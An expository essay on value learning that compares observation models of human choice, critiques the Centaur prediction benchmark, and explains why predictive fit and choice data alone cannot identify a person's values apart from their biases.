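# Whether the Most Predictive Model of Human Choice Is the Right One for Inferring Human Values

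## Observation models and the benchmarks that score them

Value learning is the problem of inferring what people want from what they do. Economists face it when they ask whether a tax or subsidy leaves people better off, and engineers face it when they build recommendation systems, route planners, or robots that learn from human demonstrations. The data are choices, such as clicks, purchases, or turns at a junction. The values behind these choices (called *utility* when the choices are one-off and *reward* when they come in sequences) are not in the data, so a value learner needs an assumption about how values produce choices. This assumption is its *observation model*, which specifies the probability of each choice given the person's values, biases, and situation.

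Psychologists have recorded enough choices, over ten million in one dataset, to rank models of human choice by how well they predict. Flexible models with no separate term for values often rank first. Whether a value learner should adopt the top-ranked model depends on what an observation model is for and what the ranking measures.

### From choices to values

Most value learners use an observation model by way of Bayes' rule. Write $U$ for the person's values, $b$ for the parameters of their biases, and $c_i$ for the choice they make in situation $x_i$. Then

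$$P(U,b \mid c_1,\dots,c_n,\,x_1,\dots,x_n)\;\propto\;P(U,b)\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(c_i \mid U,b,x_i)$$

The left side is the posterior, the learner's beliefs about values and biases after seeing $n$ choices. The prior $P(U,b)$ represents its beliefs before seeing them. Every factor in the product comes from the observation model. Summing over $b$ gives a posterior over values alone. The prior enters once and usually matters less as the data grow, but the observation model enters with every choice, so more data will not remove the effect of a mistake in it.

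The most common observation model is *Boltzmann rationality*, under which people choose options with probability proportional to the exponential of their value times a constant $\beta$:

$$P(c \mid U,x)=\frac{e^{\beta U(c)}}{\sum_{c'}e^{\beta U(c')}}$$

The sum runs over the options available in situation $x$, and $\beta$ is the rationality constant. At $\beta=0$ the person picks at random, and as $\beta$ grows they come closer to always taking the best option. If two options differ in utility by 1 and $\beta=1$, the person takes the better one with probability $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or 0.73. At $\beta=5$ the probability is 0.99.

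A toy case shows how much depends on this. A learner watches someone at work for four days. On three days she eats a biscuit from the plate on her desk, and on one she walks to the kitchen for fruit. The learner starts with two equally likely hypotheses: she values the biscuit one unit more than the fruit, or the fruit one unit more than the biscuit. Under Boltzmann rationality with $\beta=1$, each biscuit choice multiplies the odds that she prefers biscuits by 0.73/0.27, about 2.7, and the fruit choice divides them by the same amount. The learner ends up 88% confident that she prefers biscuits.

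Suppose the observation model also includes a pull of two units towards whatever is within reach, regardless of how much she values it. Someone who prefers fruit would then take the biscuit 73% of the time, and someone who prefers biscuits would take it 95% of the time. One walk to the kitchen in four days becomes strong evidence that she prefers fruit, so the same four choices now lower the learner's confidence that she prefers biscuits to 28%.

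The pull of the plate is a *bias*, a systematic way in which a person's choices depart from their values. Short-sightedness is the standard example. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) models it with hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of an outcome $d$ days away by $1+d$. A person who discounts like this takes \$100 now over \$110 tomorrow, because the \$110 is worth only \$55 to them today. Offered \$100 in 30 days or \$110 in 31, they prefer the \$110, which has a present value of \$3.44, compared with \$3.23 for the \$100. When day 30 arrives, they change their mind and take the \$100.

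Another bias is overweighting small probabilities. Someone who faces a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing \$10,000 has an expected loss of \$10. If they treat the chance as 1 in 100, they may pay up to \$100 to avoid it, and a learner that ignores the bias will attribute the payment to a strong dislike of risk. Prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's 1979 account of risky choice, includes distortions of this kind.

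### Choices in sequence

Many choices only make sense as steps towards something later. For these, the learner looks for a *reward function*, which assigns a number $r(s,a)$ to taking action $a$ in state $s$. The usual assumption is that people try to maximise the sum of these numbers over time, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor.

A *policy* $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. It describes behaviour and nothing more. An observer with enough data can estimate one by counting what people do in each state, without assuming that they are doing well by any standard. (Economists also use "policy" for taxes and regulations, a clash that Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, warn their readers about.)

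Reinforcement learning finds a good policy for a given reward function by trial and error. *Inverse reinforcement learning*, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, looks for a reward function that would explain observed behaviour. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is a model of route preferences for Google Maps, with 360 million parameters and data from 110 million trips. It improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%.

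Boltzmann rationality extends to sequences of choices by replacing the utility of an option with the value $Q(s,a)$ of an action, which is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of whatever is likely to follow. Rawat and Rust show that economists reached the same formula from a different starting point. In the economists' models, the person always picks the best action but responds to passing considerations that the observer cannot see. If those considerations follow a type 1 extreme value distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped, the choices look Boltzmann-random to the observer. So when someone takes the lower-valued option 27% of the time, the formula gives the same probabilities whether they erred on those occasions or had reasons nobody recorded.

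### The candidates

The simplest observation models are noisy-rational ones such as Boltzmann rationality, in which people pursue their values and whatever the values do not explain is noise. These models are easy to fit and invert because they have only one extra parameter to estimate.

Models with explicit biases keep the term for values and add specific ways in which choices depart from it. Evans and colleagues built one for an agent looking for a place to eat in a small grid of streets. It has parameters for utility, beliefs about which restaurants are open, strength of discounting and noise, plus a switch for whether the agent foresees its own temptations. Alice, a "naive" agent, takes the shortest route to the vegetarian café, which passes a donut store, and gives in when she reaches the store. Beth, a "sophisticated" agent, knows she would give in, so she takes a longer route that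 avoids it.

These details change the inference. In one test, the agent ends up at the donut store in two of three episodes and at the café in the other. A model without time inconsistency infers a preference for donuts and treats the café visit as noise. The model of Evans and colleagues assigns a probability of 0.59 to the agent preferring the café. This modest probability seems about right for three observations. It also depends on the prior, and rises if heavy noise is assumed to be unlikely.

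A *black-box predictor* is a flexible function, typically a neural network, that maps a situation (and perhaps the person's earlier choices) to choice probabilities, with no separate term for values. It cannot be used in Bayes' formula as it stands, because the formula requires $P(c \mid U,b,x)$, the probability of a choice under each hypothesis about the person's values, and the predictor gives only $P(c \mid x)$. Inferring values with it requires an added account of where the network represents them or how they relate to its predictions.

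### How a benchmark scores them

Benchmarks for choice models mostly use *log loss*, also known as mean negative log-likelihood. The modeller fits the parameters on one part of the data and then looks at choices that played no part in the fitting. For each of these held-out choices, take the probability that the model gave to what the person really did, and average the negative logarithms:

$$\text{log loss}=-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_t(\text{choice made})$$

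Suppose a model gave probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 to the three choices that a person went on to make. The negative logs of these probabilities are 0.11, 0.51 and 1.20, and their average, the log loss, is 0.61. Lower is better. Giving each of two options a probability of 0.5 scores 0.69, so this model is only slightly better than a coin toss, mostly because of the third choice. Log loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily. If the model gives a probability of 0.01 to a choice that the person then makes, the negative log for that choice is 4.6.

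Log loss is a good measure of prediction because, in the long run, no model can score lower than one whose probabilities match the true ones. But the score depends only on the predicted probabilities, so two models that make the same predictions get the same score even if they attribute very different values to the person. A model can therefore fit the choices well and still get the person's values wrong.

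The choice of held-out data also matters. A modeller can hold out later choices by the same people, or hold out every choice made by some people. These are quite different tests for a value learner, because values differ from person to person.

### Centaur

The best-known winner of such a contest is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) describe in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They transcribed 160 psychology experiments into plain text, with 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 participants, and named the collection Psych-101. They then trained an existing language model, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, on it. Training adjusted only added parameters, equal to 0.15% of the original network, and counted errors only on the words that recorded a human response. It took about five days on a single graphics processor.

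Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on data from 90% of the participants and tested it on the rest. Its log loss was 0.44, against 0.58 for Llama without the extra training and 0.56 for a set of models from the psychology literature, including a prospect theory model and several reinforcement learning models. This means Centaur gave a typical human response a probability of about 64%, and the psychological models about 57%. Centaur beat the psychological models in all but one experiment. It also did well on experiments outside its training data. Psych-101 had no experiments with three slot machines, but on such a task Centaur scored 0.42 and the psychological model 0.98, not much better than guessing among three options (1.10).

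Part of that lead may come from how the models were compared. Binz and colleagues fitted each psychological model with one set of parameters for everybody, while Centaur's input includes the participant's earlier choices. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, point out that researchers normally fit such models to each participant separately, and that pooling participants puts the models at a disadvantage. The objection has some merit for value learning, since a pooled model of this sort gives everyone the same tastes.

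Critics mostly accepted that Centaur predicts well and asked how it does so. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, traced much of its advantage to patterns in the order of a person's choices, such as a tendency to repeat or alternate. Centaur beat the psychological models even when the prompt left out the task, but in other tests it fell behind them once Xie and Zhu removed the choice history.

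Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, altered the prompts for four tasks where Centaur had done best. They deleted the instructions, replaced them with an order always to answer "J", or deleted everything except the choices. Centaur still beat the psychological models on all four tasks when the instructions were missing or misleading, and on two of the four when it saw only the choices. The choices-only result is the most informative, because when only the instructions are gone, the text still shows what each choice earned, and a reader could work out the task from that. The "J" test is weaker evidence against Centaur than it looks, because the record that follows the order shows a participant who plainly isn't obeying it, and a good predictor might reasonably rely on that record. Centaur did predict significantly better with the original text, so it was using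 some of the context.

Good prediction from a person's history can also hide a model's failure to behave like that person. Namazova and colleagues illustrate this with two slot machines, one of which pays out 80% of the time and the other 20%, until the odds swap halfway through. A model that repeats the last choice with a fixed probability predicts most people's moves well. (If someone repeats their last choice 90% of the time, the model's log loss is 0.33.) But when it plays by itself, it can't respond to the swap, because it ignores rewards. When Centaur played by itself, with its own earlier choices as the history, it adapted only weakly, and in some runs it stayed with the worse machine to the end. The untrained Llama adapted better, although its predictions were worse. The prediction scores in this task came from simulated players, not people, so the task shouldn't be relied on alone.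 But Namazova and colleagues used human data in a second task, on how people explore when they have more turns left, and again found that Centaur's own play missed the main human pattern. Binz and colleagues had also run that task, and reported that Centaur's scores and exploration were human-like. The two teams compared different statistics, and their disagreement is unresolved.

Other critics objected to inferring mechanism from behaviour at all. Bowers and colleagues (2025) argue in *Centaur: A model without a theory* that predicting behaviour successfully is not the same as explaining it, and report that Centaur behaves in wildly implausible ways after simple changes to the experiments. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) argue in *Not Even Wrong* that Centaur models behaviour without cognition, because the same method would fit almost any data with statistical regularities, including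 data in which memory improves as time passes. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) found in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* that other language models came close to Centaur's fit on a standard test of planning when they could consult a description of the task but had not been trained on it. If quite different systems reach similar scores, the scores are weak evidence about which of them works like a person.

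Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who worked on neither study, observed in Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* that Liu and Ding had tested only four tasks, though he thought they had shifted the burden of proof. Centaur is still useful even if its internal workings don't resemble ours. Using a study of how people choose between two products based on expert ratings, Binz and colleagues looked for choices that Centaur predicted and a simpler rule missed. Those choices suggested that people blend two rules of thumb instead of switching between them. The rule, revised to reflect this, matched Centaur's fit (71.7 against 72.5 on an index where lower is better) and remained easy to interpret. *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026) treats this procedure as a way to develop better explanatory models.

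### Should the ranking decide?

Most of the dispute over Centaur is about mechanism, but a value learner specifically needs a model that connects choices to values. Should it use the model that best predicts choices?

One view is that the most predictive model is the right one for inferring values. Each choice enters Bayes' formula through the probability the model gives it, so a model that gets those probabilities wrong adds an error to the posterior with each new choice. Held-out choices are the most plentiful evidence about which probabilities are right. Someone who takes this view can accept that Centaur has no term for values and still expect any model with such a term to predict choices at least as well as Centaur does.

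A different answer puts *identifiability* before predictive accuracy. Values are identifiable under a model if unlimited data from that model would determine them, up to differences that do not matter. Rawat and Rust warn that a model can fit observed behaviour perfectly and still return the wrong rewards if the assumption used to identify them was false. If that is the main danger, improving log loss by a few hundredths is a poor reason to give up a model whose values the data can determine.

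The remaining answer is that the criterion depends on the use. A shop that wants to predict what its customers will buy next week can use the most predictive model and ignore values. Namazova and colleagues similarly accept opaque models as simulated participants, so long as they behave like people. According to Rawat and Rust, econometricians mainly want to forecast the effects of an untried tax or rule, including whether it leaves people better off, while machine-learning researchers mainly want to train an agent from expert demonstrations. A model that is good enough for the shop may be useless to the economist, and an agent that will act on someone's inferred values in situations that person has never faced needs more from its observation model than the shop does.

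## Predicting choices versus being right about values

A model's error in predicting what people will choose is different from its error in inferring what they value, and choice benchmarks measure only the first.

### Two distances

Write $p^*(c \mid x)$ for the true probability that the person makes choice $c$ in situation $x$. Given a hypothesis $U$ about their values, the observation model supplies its own probability, $P(c \mid U,x)$. (To keep things simple, treat the size of any bias as a fixed part of the model.) The standard measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over the situations in the data:

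$$D(U)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\sum_{c}p^*(c \mid x)\,\log\frac{p^*(c \mid x)}{P(c \mid U,x)}\right]$$

This is the amount by which the model's log loss exceeds the lowest log loss any model could achieve. It is zero if the model's probabilities are right in every situation.

*Predictive fit* is the divergence that remains after the modeller adjusts the values $U$ to match the person's choices as closely as possible, $\min_U D(U)$. *Value-conditional accuracy* is the divergence at the person's true values, $D(U^*)$. It measures how closely the model predicts the choices of someone with exactly those values, so $U$ is fixed rather than fitted. Lower is better for both.

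Held-out choices are enough to rank models by predictive fit. The lowest achievable log loss is unknown, but it is the same for every model, so it doesn't affect the ranking. But calculating $D(U^*)$ requires $U^*$, which the learner is trying to find. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021) distinguishes forward models, which predict choices from preferences, from inverse models, which infer preferences from choices. Value-conditional accuracy is the accuracy of a forward model. A choice benchmark tests a weaker property, because the modeller can use whatever preferences make the predictions accurate.

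The best-fitting values have the lowest divergence by definition, so $D(U^*)$ can never be smaller than $\min_U D(U)$. Good value-conditional accuracy therefore guarantees a good fit, but a model can fit perfectly and still have terrible value-conditional accuracy. This matters because the known bounds on errors in inferred rewards rely on value-conditional accuracy.

### Pseudo-true values

What does a learner converge to if its model is wrong? White (1982), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, gave the standard answer for estimates that maximise the probability of the data. Stanford's *MLE under model misspecification* (2016), a set of lecture notes, contains a short version of the derivation. As data accumulate, the average log probability that the model gives to the observed choices approaches

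$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log P(c \mid U,x)\right]=\mathbb{E}\left[\log p^*(c \mid x)\right]-D(U)$$

The first term on the right does not depend on $U$, so making the data as probable as possible is the same as making $D(U)$ as small as possible. The estimates converge to the values that minimize $D(U)$, which statisticians call the *pseudo-true values*. If the model is correct, these are the true values, provided the data can determine them. For a wrong model, White showed only that the estimates have a well-defined limit, which may or may not match the quantity of interest.

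Bayesian learners also converge on the pseudo-true value. *Considering discrepancy when calibrating a mechanistic electrophysiology model* (2020) points out that the posterior of a misspecified model expresses uncertainty about the pseudo-true value, so a narrow posterior is not evidence that the learner is close to the true value. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) calls the pseudo-true value "the actual target of the fitting procedure" and describes a better likelihood fit as a better code for the observed data. A benchmark score seems best understood in the same way, as a measure of how compactly a model can encode what people did.

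Pseudo-true values are relevant to decisions only in special cases, according to *True and Pseudo-True Parameters* (Andrews, Barnhard and Carlson, 2026), which studies Bayesian decision-makers facing a class of linear estimation problems. Under some priors, the decision-maker's beliefs converge to the pseudo-true value, but small changes to those priors break the convergence. The paper also derives confidence intervals that cover the true parameter at the correct average rate, for every prior in the class it considers and however wrong the model is. This result may not carry over to models of human choice, which are rarely linear.

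### Crisps and fruit

In a variant of the earlier biscuit case, someone values fruit one unit more than crisps, so the utility of crisps minus the utility of fruit is −1. Her choices are Boltzmann-rational with $\beta=1$, except that she feels a temptation worth 2 units towards the crisps when the food is in front of her. The temptation doesn't change what she values, but it raises the effective gap to −1 + 2 = +1, so she chooses crisps 73% of the time. When she orders a day ahead, she feels no temptation, so the gap stays at −1 and she chooses crisps 27% of the time. Choices made with the food in front of her make up 30% of the data.

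A plain Boltzmann model has one gap for both situations, so its best fit matches her overall rate of choosing crisps, which is 0.3 × 0.73 + 0.7 × 0.27, or 41%. This corresponds to a gap of about −0.37. The log loss is about 0.676, only just better than a coin toss (0.693). The model understates her preference for fruit by almost two thirds, but still ranks fruit above crisps.

Now take a model in which she really prefers crisps by one unit but likes to think of herself as a healthy eater, which adds a bonus of 2 to fruit whenever she orders in advance. The gap in favour of crisps is +1 when the food is at hand and 1 − 2 = −1 when she orders in advance. These gaps give exactly the right choice probabilities, so the model reaches the lowest possible log loss, 0.582, even though it ranks the two foods the wrong way round.

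The temptation model, which describes how she really chooses, also scores 0.582, as does a model that estimates a separate gap for each situation. The latter estimates a gap of +1 at hand and −1 in advance, but it doesn't identify which number, if either, reflects her values.

| Model | Fitted gap | Log loss | Divergence after fitting | Divergence at the true gap | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
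| Plain Boltzmann | −0.37 | 0.676 | 0.094 | 0.139 | Fruit |
| Self-image | +1 | 0.582 | 0 | 0.330 | Crisps |
| Temptation | −1 | 0.582 | 0 | 0 | Fruit |
| Separate gaps | +1 and −1 | 0.582 | 0 | Undefined | Neither |

A benchmark would rank plain Boltzmann last, with three models tied for first. But plain Boltzmann comfortably beats the self-image model on value-conditional accuracy. If the self-image model is given her true gap of −1 and keeps the bonus for fruit, it predicts that she will order crisps in advance only 5% of the time, when she does so 27% of the time.

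Plain Boltzmann's correct ranking depends on the mix of choices in the data, though. If 70% of the data were at-hand choices instead of 30%, its fitted gap would be +0.37 and it would rank crisps first, with the same log loss as before, even though nothing about the person had changed. Steinhardt's *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification* illustrates the same problem with a straight line fitted to a curve, where the line's slope depends on which part of the curve the data come from. Unlike overfitting, this problem won't go away with more of the same data. After 10,000 choices, the standard error of the plain model's gap would be about 0.02, and the true gap would be about 30 standard errors away.

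Steinhardt also describes how such errors get into estimates of utility, and notes that calling a variable in the model "the utility function" does not make it one. His example is a model of drink purchases that has no record of the weather, although people want cold drinks on warm days. The model may attribute this preference to another variable that tracks temperature. Its estimates of everyone's utilities may become less certain, or they may move closer together so that noise can explain more of the switching. The last effect shrank the gap here from −1 to −0.37.

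### Getting values out of a black-box predictor

With enough data, a neural network would learn the probabilities of 73% and 27% with no information about temptation. Networks like this are attractive because they predict well. In *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, Liang (2025) notes that machine learning now outperforms classic economic models at predicting bargaining outcomes, choices under uncertainty, and people's future jobs and wages. But in the crisps example, the network is just the separate-gaps model with more inputs. We can infer values from it in several ways, but each requires an assumption that the choices do not provide.

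**Reading its logits as utility.** Logits are the raw scores a network converts into choice probabilities, and the difference between two of them is the log odds of choosing one option over the other. Treating them as utilities assumes people are Boltzmann-rational and that only value moves the odds. In the crisps example, this gives a utility gap of +1 at lunch and −1 the evening before, so either her values change overnight or the assumption is wrong.

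Fitting a single set of scores to all situations removes the contradiction by averaging over it. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) analysed this average for the Bradley–Terry model, which applies Boltzmann rationality to pairs of options and is the usual way to learn a reward model for a language model from human comparisons. They proved that fitting the model minimises the divergence between real and predicted choice probabilities, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. The fitted scores reproduce the real probabilities only if, for any options A, B and C, the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C equal the odds of A over C.

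Suppose people choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each 70% of the time. No set of scores can reproduce this. If the three comparisons are equally common in the data, the best-fitting scores are all equal. If the data leave out comparisons between C and A, the fitted scores put A first and C last, even though people would choose C over A 70% of the time. So the "utilities" depend partly on which comparisons were collected.

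**Using it as the bias component.** The modeller can keep an explicit utility term and let the network handle everything else:

$$P(c \mid U,x)\;\propto\;e^{U(c)+f(c,x)}$$

Here $f$ is the network's correction for the situation. If $f$ is flexible enough, it can compensate for any $U$. With a utility gap of −1, the network learns a correction of +2 at hand and 0 in advance, which is the temptation model. With a gap of +1, it learns 0 at hand and −2 in advance, which is the self-image model.

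The modeller has to restrict $f$ somehow. Engineers often penalise large corrections, assuming that people mostly do what they value. If the penalty is proportional to the absolute size of the correction, the learner infers a gap of −1, which is correct. If it is proportional to the square, the gap is −0.4. But if 70% of the data comes from at-hand choices, the absolute penalty gives +1. Using this penalty amounts to assuming that she values whatever she does in most of the recorded situations. The modeller could instead set $f$ to zero for advance orders, which gives the right answer here, but only because the modeller already knew which choices to trust. Impossibility results in inverse reinforcement learning show that this difficulty is general.

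A predictor that accepts text could be given a stated goal as part of its input. It could be told "this person prefers fruit", then "this person prefers crisps", and report the probability of each choice under both. Bayes' rule needs these probabilities to infer the person's preference from their choice. *AutoToM* (2025) and *MindZero* (2026) describe the general method, Bayesian inverse planning, which estimates how likely the observed actions would be under each hypothetical goal and belief, then uses those likelihoods to infer the person's actual goals and beliefs. *AutoToM* stresses that someone must first specify suitable mental variables and how they cause behaviour. *MindZero* adds that there may be infinitely many hypotheses, and that finding the likelihood of an action under each one takes a lot of computation because it involves planning on the person's behalf. A trained predictor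 might reduce that computation.

Inferring values with a predictor trained on people's statements and choices assumes that stated goals are values. Suppose one in five people who claim to prefer fruit really prefer crisps by one unit. The predictor will then learn that "fruit people" order crisps in advance 36% of the time, when the figure for people who really prefer fruit is 27%. The 36% is accurate for people who make the claim, but the learner needs the figure for people who really prefer fruit. A statement is also a choice about what to say. If self-image can bias an advance order towards fruit, it can also bias the answer to a question about fruit, and the learner then needs an observation model for answers. The predictor must also respond correctly to combinations of goals and situations that are rare in its training data, where nobody has checked it.

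### The inversion problem

*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2023) argues that people very often confuse predicting choices with inferring values. Its example is a smart pantry that watches what you eat and restocks your kitchen. You can't resist Doritos, so you keep only a few small bags in the house. The pantry gradually replaces them with large ones. It has learned what you will eat, but you end up eating more Doritos than you want to.

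Their argument has five steps:

1. People who build systems like the pantry usually want to know about a mental state, such as a preference or an expert's considered judgement.
2. The data record behaviour, and the mental state isn't in them.
3. Behaviour departs from the mental state in systematic ways, for instance through poor self-control, automatic responses or fatigue.
4. More data will therefore improve predictions of behaviour, but better predictions do not by themselves give better inferences about the mental state.
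5. To infer the mental state, a system needs a model of how mental states produce behaviour, which it can then invert.

They compare inferring values from choices to using sonar. A submarine commander knows only how long each ping took to return. Turning that time into a distance requires the speed of sound in water, which depends on temperature, pressure and salinity, and more pings won't reveal it. Behavioural data are easier to misread because they seem to need no interpretation.

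The claim about what builders want is the easiest to accept or reject case by case. Kleinberg and colleagues accept that a company that only wants engagement has no inversion problem. Evidence that behaviour departs from preferences comes from psychology generally, and in particular from an audit of two Facebook algorithms, one that ranked posts in the main feed and one that suggested new friends. In the United States, the feed ranked posts by friends of another race lower, even after the auditors controlled for users' interest in the content. In India, they found the same pattern for posts by Hindu users' Muslim friends. Surveyed users seemed to value the two groups' posts equally. Friend suggestions, which users consider more carefully, did not show the same pattern. In a laboratory version, time pressure seemed to increase the bias.

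The survey alone is weak evidence, since people may not want to admit to preferring posts from their own group. The comparison with friend suggestions and the time-pressure experiment don't have this weakness. They are good evidence that quick choices differ from slow ones, but they can't show that the slow ones are the real preferences.

The step about more data needs a qualification, because recording more about the situation can help a great deal. If the crisps dataset didn't record whether food was at hand, plain Boltzmann would fit it perfectly. Any model could learn only that she picks crisps 41% of the time, and the best achievable log loss would be 0.676. Adding a column for whether food was at hand exposes the misfit. Kleinberg and colleagues give a similar example. Radiologists may make as many as 25% more errors at the end of a shift than at the beginning, yet to their knowledge,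 developers who automate radiology typically don't record how long the radiologist had been working.

Still, that column would show only that fresh and tired radiologists read scans differently. Everyone trusts the fresh one because a diagnosis can be correct or incorrect. The standard is even clearer in the paper's baseball example, where a robot umpire trained on human umpires' calls would learn a strike zone shorter and wider than the one in the rule book. There is no such standard for whether a person should want crisps. Kleinberg and colleagues instead define "preferences" as what people would choose if they chose more deliberately and consciously, and they concede that nobody can hope to measure true preferences. If ordering a day ahead counts as more deliberate, this definition favours the temptation model over the self-image model. The definition is a reasonable normative assumption,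 but a critic who thinks that people put on a show when they plan could reject it without disputing the data.

Their practical proposals are fairly modest. Platforms could compare more automatic behaviour, such as clicking, with more deliberate behaviour, such as reading an article to the end. Inversion matters most where the two diverge. But even the most deliberate behaviour on record may be somewhat automatic. Estimating what people would do with full deliberation therefore means extrapolating beyond the data, which requires an explicit mathematical model of how the bias shrinks as deliberation increases. Most psychological theories give only the direction of a bias, not its size.

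A company could also survey a small sample of users about what they really want, learn how their answers relate to their behaviour, and apply that relationship to everyone else, as long as it is stable. Inversion can be useful even when it is incomplete. Search engines improved once engineers used eye tracking to measure people's tendency to click on whatever is near the top of the page, and allowed for it. Even pantry software that only allowed for the possibility that you didn't want the Doritos would be an improvement.

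### The case for fit

Even granting all of this, a defender of predictive fit has a strong reply. If a model predicts choices poorly even with the values that fit best, it also predicts them poorly with any others, including the true ones, so something in the model is false. Because the learner fits the model by adjusting the values, the inferred values tend to compensate for whatever the model leaves out. Evans and colleagues warn that if a bias repeatedly keeps someone from choosing an option they prefer, a learner that treats these failures as random error may conclude that they don't prefer it.

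Steinhardt and Evans simulated this with procrastination in a post on misspecified inverse reinforcement learning. Someone has nine days to write a paper and does it on the last possible day. Writing takes one unit of effort, and the learner has to infer how much she values finishing. An agent with no bias or noise would start on day one or never, since waiting only makes the reward slightly smaller. After six days of delay, a learner that assumes optimal choice plus noise assigns a very high probability to finishing being worth less to her than the effort. When she writes the paper, the learner infers that her choices are very noisy, and its estimate of how much she values finishing returns to roughly where it started. A learner that allows for hyperbolic discounting never assigns a high probability to her not caring.

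In cases like this, a model that fits choices better also infers values more accurately. Replacing the plain Boltzmann model with the temptation model also does both, cutting the log loss from 0.676 to 0.582 and correcting the gap. In the restaurant example of Evans and colleagues, the model that wrongly infers a preference for donuts also makes vaguer predictions about future choices, so it would score worse on a benchmark.

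The agents are imaginary, so Evans and colleagues used human judgement as the standard for whether an inferred preference is wrong. They showed 50 people the same three episodes, and 54% inferred that the agent preferred the café, close to the model's 59%. The 54% figure has a margin of error of seven points, so it is compatible with an even split, but it suggests that people don't just count visits. A separate group of 120 people rated explanations of the agent's routes and gave the highest ratings to those about giving in to temptation or avoiding it.

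The defender's reply works well against models that fit badly, but less well for choosing between imperfect models, and in practice all models are imperfect. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A model that assumes this person enjoys boring tasks is right 99% of the time. A model that accounts for the goal could be right every time, but small errors elsewhere may lower its accuracy below 99%. Log loss can also favor the wrong model. If the "enjoys boredom" model predicts another boring day with 99% confidence every day, its average log loss is 0.056, including a heavy penalty on the final day. A model that accounts for the goal but gives only 94% probability to the right action each day averages 0.062, which is a worse score.

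Steinhardt and Evans consider the objection that real data are richer than this, so a good model could detect that someone who studies for an exam studies differently from someone who enjoys studying. They find the objection reasonable but not reassuring. Linguists expected language models built on the tree structure of sentences to beat models that treat text as a simple sequence, but the sequence models were better at predicting the next word. The tree structure mattered too rarely to affect average performance. The moments that show a person's goals most clearly may also be too rare to affect how well a model predicts choices on average.

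Testing models in more varied situations, including ones that separate enjoyment from ambition, could help. If the student is offered a shortcut to the qualification, the "enjoys boredom" model will fail. For some biases, even this is not enough. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if a perfectly effective treatment existed, perhaps because he is in denial about the risks or sure that he would relapse. The theory that he values smoking predicts his behavior correctly across a wide range of circumstances. They still think an assistant serving him shouldn't offer him cigarettes at random moments, and they conclude that predicting actions is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for learning values.

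Predicting choices well does not seem sufficient for getting values right, and the self-image model is a small example. Nor is it necessary for reaching useful conclusions, since plain Boltzmann ranked fruit first despite its poor fit. But a fully correct observation model has to predict well, because $D(U^*)$ can't be smaller than $\min_U D(U)$, so poor fit is a legitimate reason to doubt a model.

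Steinhardt and Evans see one way that predicting choices could still be a good guide to values. People who spend longer on a decision, consult experts or try out the options first may choose more in line with their values. If so, a learner could aim to predict what people would choose after enough reflection. This approach would require a normative assumption much like the one in Kleinberg and colleagues' definition, and turning the approach into a practical and safe algorithm remains difficult.

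## Why choices alone do not separate values from biases

Suppose a choice model gave the right probabilities in every situation a person could face, so that no other model could predict better. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, considers what a value learner could do with something similar in a post on what he calls the easy goal inference problem. He gives the learner unlimited computing power and a lookup table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and asks only for a reasonable approximation to what that person wants. Christiano thinks the problem is wide open even in this form, and still very hard if the person lives in a toy world and makes fairly simple decisions.

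### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, explain why the lookup table is not enough. They model a person as a pair made up of a *planner* $p$ and a reward function $R$. The reward function gives every action in every state a number between −1 and 1. The planner turns a reward function into a policy, so it contains all of the person's skill, biases and habits. It has the same role as an observation model, but returns a definite action instead of probabilities. They assume the learner knows the policy $\pi$ perfectly, and call a pair *compatible* with that policy if $p(R)=\pi$.

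For any policy $\pi$ and any reward function $R$, some planner returns $\pi$ when given $R$. The planner that returns $\pi$ for every reward function proves this. Armstrong and Mindermann call the proof trivial, and the planner does seem contrived because it ignores the reward. But a more responsive planner would also work, such as one that returns $\pi$ for $R$ and an optimal policy for every other reward function.

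More data can't help, because every compatible pair gives a probability of 1 to everything the person does. The likelihoods in Bayes' rule cancel, which leaves

$$\frac{P(p,R \mid \pi)}{P(p',R' \mid \pi)}=\frac{P(p,R)}{P(p',R')}$$

If two explanations fit a person's choices equally well, observing those choices doesn't change the learner's prior odds between them. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as a case of David Hume's point that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is.

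To remove the noise from the crisps example, suppose she always takes crisps when the food is in front of her and always orders fruit when she chooses a day ahead. Each row below gives a competing explanation that reproduces this behaviour exactly. The numbers are the reward for crisps minus the reward for fruit.

| Explanation | At hand | In advance | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully rational | +1 | −1 | Takes the better option |
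| Fully anti-rational | −1 | +1 | Takes the worse option |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Follows a fixed habit |
| Tempted | −1 | −1 | Adds 2 to crisps at hand, then takes the higher |
| Tempted, reversed | +1 | +1 | Flips the sign of her values, then chooses as in the row above |

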